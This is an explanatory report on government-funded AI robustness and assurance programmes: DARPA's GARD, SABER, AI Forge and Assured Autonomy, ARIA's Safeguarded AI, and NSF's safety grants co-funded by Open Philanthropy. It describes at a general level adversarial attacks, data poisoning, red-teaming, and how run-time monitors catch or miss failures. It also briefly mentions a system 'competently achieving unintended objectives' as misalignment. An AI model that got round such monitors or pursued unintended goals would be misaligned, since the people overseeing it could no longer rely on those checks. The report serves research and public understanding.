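DARPA offered procurement contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", which are agreements outside the usual procurement rules. It did not fix the size of awards in advance, and it reserved the right to fund a project in stages. Teams generally did not have to contribute their own money. DARPA expected most of the work to be fundamental research that teams could publish without restriction, but they had much less freedom to choose their goals.

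The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024, about a twentieth of what SEMATECH had spent in a typical year. It requested nothing for 2025 because the work was ending.

Hava Siegelmann designed the programme as its first manager, and Draper took over shortly before the research started. He put the number of participating organisations at 13 in an interview with Federal News Network and at about 15 in the podcast. Universities developed most of the defences, while companies did most of the work on testing.

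Intel led one defence team with the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), in what it called a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The team tried to make object detection more reliable by checking whether results were coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, if a system reads a sign as "stop" in one frame of a video and "45 mph" in the next, at least one reading is probably wrong.

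Two Six Technologies, a defence technology company, developed the main testbed. IBM worked on a library of attacks and defences. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, supplied datasets and test scenarios, and Google Research wrote training material. DARPA also credits the University of Chicago with helping to create the shared tools.

### Why the builders did not grade their own work

DARPA did not allow organisations it chose to build defences to join the evaluation team, because it wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and get objective results. It also had a government evaluator design the test scenarios and run the tests on the evaluation team's testbed.

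The rule particularly suits robust accuracy, because a defence looks better when testers make less effort. A team grading its own defence has a reason to stop looking for attacks early. Even an honest team may overlook an attack, since people tend to test for the problems they had in mind when designing the system. DARPA (2021) said researchers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, but then found that it failed after minor changes.

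The separation had limits. Teams had plenty of notice to consider the scenarios before a test and could join the discussion about which to use. DARPA also used only published attacks and told teams not to develop new ones for their research. The evaluation team added attacks as other researchers published them, and adapted them where necessary. But a determined opponent would study a particular defence and invent an attack to beat it, which is a harder test than DARPA promised to set.

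### The public tools

In December 2021 DARPA announced the public release of the programme's tools. The central one was Armory, the testbed, which lets researchers run known attacks against a defence in a chosen scenario, then change the scenario to see whether the result holds up. Others can repeat the same test, so they can compare defences without relying on each inventor's own setup. Draper hoped that organisations buying AI systems would also use Armory to find out how vulnerable a product was before deploying it.

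Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a code library that lets developers attack and defend their own models. ART covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, and attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data. IBM created ART, and Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). Only the improvements can be credited to GARD, and IBM might have made some of them anyway.

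The APRICOT dataset helps researchers study physical patches that confuse object detectors. Physical attacks are hard to compare because the result can depend on the lighting, camera and angle. With a shared dataset, researchers can test different defences under the same conditions.

Google's training material included defences that researchers already knew to be broken, which DARPA called "test dummies". These defences represented common ideas for protecting a model. Students could try to break them and learn how a weak defence might appear strong.

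### Whether the defences worked

DARPA does not seem to have published a scorecard showing which teams met its targets. This makes the programme hard to judge, because meeting those targets was what it had most clearly promised. Although DARPA had worked to get objective results, outsiders could not see how the defences compared.

In March 2024 Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical attacks, and that DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. But a state-of-the-art defence may still fail often, because if existing defences withstand 45% of attacks, a new one needs to withstand only 50% to be the best available.

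Draper was more cautious in his 2023 interview. He did not expect any single defence to work forever, and he said that greater robustness usually means some loss of accuracy. He hoped that developers would share new defences through ART as new attacks appeared, much as software companies send out security updates. This plan is sensible but far more modest than restoring 95% of lost accuracy. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, likewise predicted that such defences would be one layer of a wider security strategy.

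According to Draper, GARD made even less progress on theory. Cryptographers can estimate how much harder a code becomes to break when they lengthen its key. Draper wanted a similar way to estimate how much protection a defence gives an AI system, but he said there was "still a long way to go".

The testing tools are probably GARD's most lasting product. Draper expected IBM to keep working on ART after 2024 and Two Six to keep working on Armory, which now also has a simpler version for general users, *Armory-library*. Testing was one of the programme's three original aims, and better tests were badly needed because researchers often overestimated their defences.

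Adversarial robustness remains unsolved in 2026. In a June research roadmap, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA describes static defences as insufficient against attackers who adapt. It also asks for common metrics, realistic benchmarks and new testbeds to replace "ad-hoc evaluations". GARD was supposed to provide much of this, but the designers of its Armory testbed were mainly thinking of systems that interpret images, video and sound. DARPA now also wants to test AI agents that use tools and work together.

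### SABER and military systems

GARD was basic research, and DARPA excluded attacks on military systems from it. In March 2025 DARPA announced a programme to carry out such attacks, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had a well-developed way to assess the AI systems already on the battlefield.

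Most earlier demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model. A real enemy might be able to do neither, but it could combine an attack on the AI with an ordinary cyberattack. SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises over 24 months.

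SABER pays for new attacks, while GARD paid for defences and used attacks that other people had published. SABER covers much the same kind of AI as GARD did. When a potential bidder asked about language models, DARPA replied in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the programme focused on discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) that the defence company BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million SABER contract.

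### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a broader programme, in which DARPA would work with US CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large funder of American university research, on adversarial robustness, control and interpretability. Interpretability is the study of how and why AI models behave as they do. DARPA defines control as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which is close to the usual meaning of alignment.

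DARPA and NSF launched that programme on June 1, 2026, in collaboration with US CAISI, according to an announcement also titled *AI Forge* (2026). At a workshop they held in January, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on 15 research challenges. Universities will lead the projects, and the organisers want to give them access to the large models and computing power they usually lack.

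DARPA argues that these problems need public money because they matter for national security but have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them. This argument is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few companies need an AI agent that can work across levels of secret information without leaking any of it, but many would pay for one that stops and asks for help when unsure, and may well develop it without a grant.

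GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's website, says that Riverside Research, a non-profit, collects universities' applications and a governing council chooses the winners, who get 12 months for their projects. Funding in the first round was limited to $1.5 million per project. Only American universities and military academies can apply, and lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, whereas GARD was open to foreign organisations.

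The research has been slower to begin. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. By November, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the organisers had posted a second set of challenges and added AI assurance, which concerns the evidence needed to trust a system on a particular mission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives US CAISI's new name in its title.

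AI Forge separates choosing projects from judging them less strictly than GARD. Under the published procedure, researchers demonstrate their results to the same governing council that selected them, and the procedure mentions no independent evaluation team like GARD's. The council members don't build the systems, but they have an interest in their choices succeeding. Each project lasts only a year, which also leaves less time for others to test whether a promising result survives a serious attack.

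## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and later work on guarantees

GARD dealt with inputs that an opponent has altered, but an ordinary shadow can also confuse a neural network. In 2017 DARPA started the Assured Autonomy programme to make vehicles and aircraft safer when they rely on machine learning to see or steer. Its teams found and fixed many failures in one experimental aircraft system. The field's mathematical proofs covered much less, and later programmes in the United States and Britain are trying to extend them.

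### Assurance before and during operation

DARPA (2017) announced the Assured Autonomy programme as a way to make driverless vehicles and unmanned aircraft more predictable. Its manager, Sandeep Neema, argued that testing alone would take far too long. In *Assured Autonomy*, Neema (2017) cited a RAND estimate that such testing would require 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

Engineers often justify a system's safety with an assurance case, a chain of reasoning from evidence to a claim. For example, they might claim that an aircraft will not leave the runway while taxiing, based on test results showing that the camera software finds the centreline, the steering responds and the brakes work. A learned component weakens this kind of argument because tests on sunny mornings may reveal little about how it behaves on a cloudy afternoon.

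DARPA therefore wanted "continual assurance". This begins with design-time verification, in which engineers use proofs or systematic tests to check that a system meets its requirements before it enters service. A run-time monitor then checks during operation whether the conditions those results depend on still hold. Suppose tests show that a network locates the centreline accurately as long as the images resemble its training data. If the monitor detects an unfamiliar image, the test results no longer apply, and the system should slow down, stop or hand over to something safer.

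### Targets and teams

DARPA divided the work into design-time tools, monitors, assurance cases that update during operation, and vehicles on which to try everything out. It planned three phases lasting 18, 15 and 15 months, from 2018 to 2022. Neema's brief promised several awards in each area but gave no total budget. It did include some illustrative targets:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
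| Quantities describing the system, such as speed or heading | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing used by monitors | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Physical trials, compared with current practice | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |

Neema put current practice at 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, so meeting the last target would have reduced the number to between 10 and 100. But DARPA told bidders to propose their own measures, so these targets were not binding, while GARD's were firmer.

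Organisations chosen to provide vehicles could not also win awards to develop the assurance tools. Boeing provided an aircraft and worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace, and SGT, a contractor that became part of the engineering company KBR. Collins Aerospace brought in Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on an off-road vehicle, and Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater one.

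After the first phase, DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported successful demonstrations on all three kinds of vehicle but gave no failure rates. The research papers on Boeing's aircraft system are more informative.

### TaxiNet and its mistakes

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing films the view ahead. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

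Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give a steering rule for a small version of the system:

steering angle = −0.74 × distance from centreline − 0.44 × heading error

If the aircraft is two metres to the right of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the controller should steer 1.48 degrees to the left. But if the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is one metre to the left of the centreline, the controller steers 0.74 degrees to the right, towards the edge of the runway.

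Boeing wanted TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. To find out when it failed, the Berkeley team and Boeing ran it in a flight simulator. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, with different weather, times of day and starting positions. Some runs began up to eight metres from the centreline, so the team relaxed the requirement to give the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there.

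The aircraft met the requirement in only 55% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. When the researchers gave the controller the aircraft's true position in the failed cases, it always met the requirement, so the network's position estimates had caused the failures.

Some causes were easy to find. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light and veered off where another runway crossed its own. But it also struggled on clear afternoons, when the runway was bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the image at those times, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared.

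They then retrained the network with the same number of images, chosen from a wider range of conditions:

| Network | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Trained on varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with extra images from trouble spots | 86% | 0.5% |

This large improvement came from choosing better images rather than collecting more. But the last network still strayed several metres at the runway crossing, and it did worse than the other retrained networks over the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

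### Monitors and fallbacks

A monitor has to notice trouble without knowing the right answer. One way is to measure how unusual an image is. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Training makes the numbers for ordinary images cluster around zero. The monitor then calculates a familiarity score:

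score = e^(−(z₁² + z₂² + …) / 2κ)

The z values are the compressed numbers, and κ is a scaling constant. If κ is 2, an image compressed to the two numbers 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.88, while one compressed to 3 and 2 scores 0.04. The monitor could treat the second image as a reason to slow down. However, the network may read an unfamiliar image correctly or misread a familiar one.

KBR's monitor, described in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), estimated the danger more directly by calculating the probability that the aircraft was actually within two metres of the centreline. It used the camera image, a check for unusual images, the network's recent estimates and a model of how the aircraft moves, and it also forecast this probability about two seconds ahead. If the chance of being further out reached 30%, the monitor no longer classified the aircraft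 as safely on course. The system turned the monitor's results into commands to continue, slow down or stop.

The researchers tested the monitor in simulated conditions that neither it nor the network had seen during development. In one test, a network trained in clear weather operated under a midday overcast. Its own position estimates revealed 1% of the real deviations beyond two metres, while the monitor caught 99%. In another test, just before noon in clear weather, the monitor caught 80% and the network's estimates 20%.

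The monitor also raised false alarms in 20% of the overcast cases where the aircraft was on course. If, hypothetically, the aircraft was off course in 50 of 1,000 overcast checks, the monitor would catch nearly all 50 but also raise 190 false alarms, so about four in five alarms would be wrong. Stopping the aircraft this often on a runway would cause other problems.

Collins tried to reduce unnecessary stops by using several monitors. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the preferred monitor, which tracks the aircraft's position with GPS. If GPS is missing or less accurate, the system can use conventional software that looks for the centreline. If both are unavailable, it falls back on motion sensors. The aircraft can continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens its stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time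 to recover.

To test this, Collins used badly trained networks, including one trained only on morning images that had to taxi the aircraft at 4 p.m. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, but Cofer's slides don't include a success rate. The slides also raise the awkward question of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself. GPS is much easier to check than a neural network, but an aircraft that can rely on GPS has less need for the network.

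Researchers at Berkeley instead trained a monitor to predict failures from conditions such as the weather and time of day. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) reports that the monitor flagged TaxiNet as unreliable on clear afternoons, but the aircraft still left the runway where long skid marks covered the centreline. The researchers then gave the monitor information about skid marks, and it switched to a safe controller in time. That controller was a simple program standing in for a human pilot, so the test did not show whether a real pilot could take over quickly enough.

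The teams also tried their methods on a small real aircraft. DARPA reported that the aircraft steered around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured the camera.

### A proof for a much smaller network

None of these tests could show that the aircraft would always stay on the runway. Katz and colleagues at Stanford set out to prove this for a small version of TaxiNet, with funding from NASA and the NSF rather than DARPA.

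The version of TaxiNet that KBR monitored took in colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image, and had about 100 layers and over two million adjustable values. The version in the proof used greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) had given it only 32 hidden units in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, partly so that a verification tool could analyse it quickly.

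Even 128 pixels were too many to check directly. If each pixel could only be black or white, there would still be about 3 × 10^38 possible images, and most would look nothing like a runway. Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate realistic runway images from four numbers. Two of these describe the aircraft's position and heading, and the others account for variations such as where the dashes of the centreline appear. They then joined this generator to the controller to make a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

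The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 small cells. For each cell, they calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. They used these limits to work out which cells the aircraft might reach next. By repeating the calculation, they could identify every starting cell from which no path led off the runway.

The proof covered almost any starting position on the runway, as long as the aircraft was pointing roughly the right way. It also showed that an aircraft starting within ten degrees of the right heading would settle near the centreline within 16 seconds.

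The guarantee's weakness is that it holds only for images the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work, although those conditions had caused trouble in Berkeley's tests. They measured how closely the generator could match its training images, which is useful but cannot show what those images left out.

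### Verification tools

Most tools of this kind work with ranges. If an input lies between 0 and 1, for example, the tool calculates the range of values each unit in the network could produce, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. If every value in the output range is safe, the network is safe for every input in the original range.

These calculations may produce ranges that are wider than necessary. Suppose two units both copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always zero, but a tool that doesn't track the connection between the two units will report a range from −1 to 1. This range is valid because it contains the right answer, but it may be too wide to prove anything.

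NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt, tracks such connections with mathematical objects called star sets. It can calculate exact ranges for some networks or use faster approximations. *NNV* (Johnson, 2020) reports tests of the tool on an adaptive cruise control system and on ACAS Xu, a set of networks with 300 hidden units each that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Verisig* (Ivanov and Weimer, 2018) checks a neural network together with the machine it controls. It uses the fact that the sigmoid, a common S-shaped function in neural networks, solves a simple differential equation. Verisig can therefore describe the network and the machine in the same mathematical language and check both with existing tools for analysing physical systems.

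In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) extended NNV to support video, medical scans and models of power grids. In one test, they checked whether small errors in a network's stored values could change its answers, using a network with 2,304 hidden units that reads handwritten digits. For 69 of 100 images, NNV proved that errors of up to 0.2% in one layer could not change the answer, compared with 13 for an earlier method. NNV could not determine whether such errors could change the answer for the other 31.

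*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results of an annual competition between such tools. NNV came fifth of 13, and the winner was alpha-beta-CROWN, which several universities develop. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, because a false proof of safety is much worse than no proof. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

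DARPA released the programme's tools publicly for commercial and military use. NNV's most visible users are researchers, who enter it in competitions and teach it in tutorials. There is little public evidence that aircraft makers or regulators rely on it to approve products.

### What these methods can show about large models

Exact verification is far from feasible for today's largest language models. Tumlin and colleagues explain that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of units whose behaviour changes within the input range. Approximate methods are faster, and alpha-beta-CROWN can handle transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. But an approximation that works on a small transformer may be too loose to prove anything about a very large one.

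Besides size, another obstacle is specifying what to prove. "Stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline" is a precise requirement, but nobody knows how to write "do not deceive the user" as a range of acceptable outputs. Proving that a model's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly would not show that the answer is honest.

NNV3 also offers statistical guarantees based on samples, which scale much better. As a simpler example, if a model passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. This assumes that real use resembles the tests, which may not be true when users are trying to make the model misbehave.

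For now, formal methods are more useful for the software around a large model than for the model itself. For example, engineers might prove that an AI agent cannot send a payment without a person's approval, even though they can't predict what the agent will try to do.

### AI Quantified and Safeguarded AI

DARPA has since tried several other approaches. One programme develops systems that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules that people can inspect. According to MeriTalk, it aims to produce evidence that justifies confidence in such systems. A newer programme, CLARA, has a similar goal and offers up to $2 million per project over two years, according to *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

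AI Quantified, which DARPA opened to bidders in 2024, aims for more general results. Its premise is that mathematics and better measurement can together guarantee what an AI system can do. Some teams work on the theory and others on how to test it. A good theory might predict how a model will perform on a class of problems, whereas an ordinary benchmark measures performance only on the questions it contains.

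Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is also a partner in the Alignment Project, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan covered mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications. Experts would use the tools to describe a system such as an electricity grid and state what must never happen to it. An AI would then propose a way to run the grid and prove that it met those requirements, and a much simpler program would check the proof. ARIA meant to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning. It seems to have dropped that plan in late 2025, as general-purpose models improved, and put more effort into the mathematical tools.

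Sceptics doubt that anyone can describe the real world accurately enough for such proofs to matter. The TaxiNet case supports this doubt, because a proof based on images without shadows would have remained valid while the aircraft drifted off course. Even Torfah and colleagues, who work on these methods, call complete correctness unrealistic for monitors of AI systems.

Supporters can reply that every safety argument depends on assumptions, and that a formal proof at least forces people to write them down. Others can then challenge the assumptions, and monitors can check some of them during operation. This reply is fairly convincing for an electricity grid, which engineers already model in detail and which can fall back on conventional controls. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because its behaviour depends on people, who are much harder to model.

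## The National Science Foundation's safety grants with Open Philanthropy

Assured Autonomy was due to finish in 2022. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked American researchers for proposals on much the same problem, showing that a system with a learned component is safe in conditions its designers did not foresee. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on this programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Some of the money came from two private donors, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy advises on large charitable grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The donors had no vote on which researchers won grants, but they very probably helped choose the subject.

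### The money

In NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals, the agency offered $10 million in each of two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. It offered grants of two sizes:

| | Foundation projects | Synergy projects |
|---|---|---|
| Largest budget | $800,000 | $1.5 million |
| Longest duration | 3 years | 4 years |
| Grants per round | Up to 5 | Up to 4 |

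A full set of grants at the largest size would have cost $10 million. NSF slightly exceeded that in the first round, announcing 11 projects worth $10.9 million, or just under $1 million each. It does not seem to have announced a total for the 2024 round. CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled machines, lists two grants from that round, one led by Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University and the other by Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech. Both run until September 2027.

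The call does not state how much each side contributed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. Good Ventures usually pays for such grants, so the two donors' names probably refer to a single contribution. If so, and if NSF spent what it planned, the donors paid a quarter of the cost and taxpayers paid the other $15 million.

Universities could not improve their chances by offering to add money of their own, because NSF prohibited it.

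### Evidence for a whole system

Michael Littman, who ran one of the NSF divisions involved, told Federal News Network that he wanted software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. Engineers know how to allow for metal fatigue in a bridge, but a learning system is harder to plan for because its behaviour can change with the data it receives.

Developers usually test a learned component on a fixed set of examples and report how many it gets right. NSF considered this weak evidence of safety. Suppose a car's camera software misses a pedestrian in 1% of video frames, and this is dangerous only if it misses ten frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing any given ten consecutive frames would be 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. But if the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat at night, whatever made the software miss the first frame will probably make it miss the next nine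 as well. The 1% figure, though correct, is therefore little help in predicting whether the car will stop.

NSF therefore asked for evidence about the system "end to end", which here means the camera, the software, the brakes and the road. Every proposal had to describe the learned components, explain in plain English what safety meant for the system, list the assumptions about its surroundings that safety depended on, and give a plan for testing the safety claim. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of these. Applicants for the larger grants also had to experiment on an actual learning system.

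NSF wanted systems to withstand "unknown unknowns", which was in some tension with its demand that researchers state the assumptions under which their systems were safe, because nobody can list conditions they haven't thought of. In its call, NSF addressed this by seeking better monitoring for unexpected hazards and odd behaviour, including after a system enters service. DARPA had taken the same approach in Assured Autonomy, where a monitor could stop the aircraft when the camera images looked unfamiliar.

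NSF would not fund projects that improved safety only by raising accuracy on standard tasks, which companies already have plenty of reason to do. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, the subject of GARD. The failures it cared about included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". A delivery robot that keeps to its schedule by driving along the pavement would be an example. This is close to what AI safety researchers mean by misalignment, and it is the part of the call most obviously related to Open Philanthropy's interest in risks from advanced AI.

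### Who chose the projects

NSF reviewed the proposals through its normal procedure. A programme officer sends each proposal to outside experts, usually three to ten, who rate it in writing or discuss it as a panel. The officer considers their advice and recommends to a division director whether to fund the proposal. After the director approves an award, a grants officer checks the finances and commits the money.

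The call says that the donors "will only observe the review process" and that NSF makes the decisions. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The donors could read the proposals, the panels' summaries, and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. NSF also agreed to share the researchers' annual and final reports with them.

This access is useful because a funder that reads every application, including the rejected ones, gets a good picture of who works in a field and what they would do with more money. Programme officers also knew that the donors were watching and might not give again. Neither of these gave the donors a vote, and there is no evidence that they tried to influence a decision.

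The call is much less explicit about the choice of topic. It followed about a year of negotiation and describes the programme as building on the "joint goals" of NSF and the two donors, but it does not say who drafted the scope or whether the donors had to approve it. The donors probably had a say in what the money was for, since they contributed $5 million.

### Robots, drones and a little generative AI

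One of the 2023 grants went to the University of Pennsylvania for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The project's title includes the word "conformal", which refers to a statistical method for putting a limit on a model's errors that does not require understanding how the model works. The university's GRASP Laboratory, which studies robotics, won one grant of each size that year.

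Suppose a robot estimates its distance from obstacles. Engineers take n test measurements and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To get a limit that the next error will exceed with a probability of at most α, they pick the error at position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 measurements and an α of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 40 centimetres, the next error has at least a 90% chance of being 40 centimetres or less, so the robot can allow that much extra room. But a robot that takes 50 measurements on a trip might still exceed the limit about five times. Reducing α to 0.1% would help, but it would require at least 999 test measurements. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the next measurement comes from the same conditions as the tests, while NSF's hardest requirement concerned what happens when conditions differ.

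The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina won a grant to work on "guaranteed tubes". In control engineering, a tube is a zone around a planned path that a vehicle will provably stay inside, as long as disturbances such as wind remain below a stated strength. If a drone half a metre wide can drift up to one metre either way, it needs a gap of 2.5 metres. If it learns enough about the wind to cut the drift to half a metre, it needs only 1.5 metres. The team planned a system called Data-enabled Simplex that would let vehicles learn this way and adapt to unexpected changes. Tucker, writing for the Illinois mechanical engineering department, quotes the team's leader, Naira Hovakimyan, calling the award "very prestigious". Such prestige is one benefit to a donor of working through NSF, since it may attract academics who would take less notice of a private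 grant.

Harvard's project was closer to the donors' main concern. Its researchers proposed checks, fail-safes and mathematical assurances that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Illinois shared a grant for testing and enforcing limits on what AI programs generate. Most of the other nine projects were about vehicles, robots, power grids or reinforcement learning. For example, the University of Virginia planned to find rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and then correct the software. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a joint project with the University of Nebraska-Lincoln to give both yes-or-no and numerical answers about a system's safety.

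It is hard to say what the $20 million produced, because NSF's announcement describes plans and the agency does not seem to have compiled a list of the resulting papers. Researchers must write a public summary of their results within 120 days after their grant ends. Three-year grants from the first round were due to end around late 2026, so many of these summaries may appear in 2027 or later.

### The 2025 workshop

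In February 2025 the grant-holders met in Philadelphia with other safety researchers and several NSF officials. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) presents the results and is more useful as a list of open problems than as a record of findings.

Every applicant had to define safety, and the participants' definitions differed. Some meant that a system stays within set limits, such as a drone that never hits the ceiling. Others meant resistance to attack. A third group focused on the people around the system, and thought that a model giving the right answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. The participants agreed that context matters, since a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

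They also acknowledged the same limits in their formal verification and run-time monitors that Assured Autonomy had encountered. They added that many robustness tests alter images artificially, although rain or fog is more often the problem outdoors.

Most of the grant-holders came from control theory, formal methods and research on computer-controlled machines. The organisers had invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory to widen the group, and the agenda they proposed included chatbots, AI agents and the attacks that NSF had excluded two years earlier. Alur and colleagues make a version of the spillover argument for public funding, saying that industry gives safety less priority because it is hard to profit from. Many of the participants would be likely to apply for such funding, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

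### After the second round

NSF had promised only two rounds, and it has not run a third. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now labeled "archived". The agency returned to the subject in June 2026 as DARPA's partner in AI Forge.

In 2025 the Trump administration began ending or suspending existing NSF grants in large numbers, including at universities that took part in the programme. Shan (2025), in *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*, counted 280 suspended grants at UCLA, 65 of them from the computing directorate that ran the programme. UCLA's share of the project with Illinois may well have been one of them. If so, the interruption was probably short, because a federal judge ordered NSF to restore the university's grants less than two weeks later, according to UCLA's *2025 Federal Administration Transition* (2025).

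The University of California, Berkeley, a partner in two of the 2023 projects, had at least 18 grants suspended in April 2026 despite a court injunction, a lawyer for the researchers told Newsday.

None of these accounts mentions a grant from the safety programme, so no termination is confirmed, but the public record is too incomplete to rule one out. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks the cuts, found that NSF had not updated its list of terminated grants since June 2025, and suspensions do not appear in public grant records. At least some of the work seems to be continuing. GrantEngine, a commercial site that copies federal records, lists a grant of up to $400,000 under the partnership that runs until July 2027, for a project that uses small self-driving cars in its tests.

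### Could a donor steer a public agency?

The objection to this kind of arrangement is that a private donor can direct far more public research than it pays for. NSF's usual reply would be that its own reviewers and officials chose the projects. That is true, and the safeguards were real, but it does not address the objection, because the call for proposals had already committed the $20 million to AI safety. Reviewers could only compare the proposals they received, and could not have decided that the money would do more good in cryptography or database research.

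Another reply is that the donors' money was extra. How far this helps depends on what NSF would have done without them, which nobody outside the negotiations knows. Assuming that the donors gave $5 million and NSF gave $15 million, these are some of the possibilities:

| What NSF would have done with its $15 million | Extra safety research | Public money redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Spent it all on AI safety | $5 million | None |
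| Spent $5 million on AI safety, the rest on other research | $15 million | $10 million |
| Spent it all on other research | $20 million | $15 million |

The two defences of the programme conflict, because the partnership could only add more than the donors' own $5 million by moving public money. In the first row, the donors steered no public money and added only their $5 million. In the last row, they got four dollars of safety research for each dollar they gave, which is excellent value for a philanthropist and is exactly what the objection is about.

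Whether that is bad depends partly on the subject. Safety research has wide public benefits, and NSF's leaders said they wanted it. The amounts were also tiny for an agency that spends more than $9 billion a year. Private co-funding was not unusual at NSF. One call for AI research institutes, reproduced by USC, had the Simons Foundation, Capital One and Intel as partners, and the last two are companies with a commercial interest in AI. The Alignment Project also mixes public and philanthropic money.

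The list of winners is the best evidence that the donors did not control selection. Open Philanthropy categorized its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, but most of the first-round money went to engineers working on robots, vehicles and power systems. Some of that research could matter for more advanced AI, but a donor free to choose would probably have picked more projects like Harvard's.

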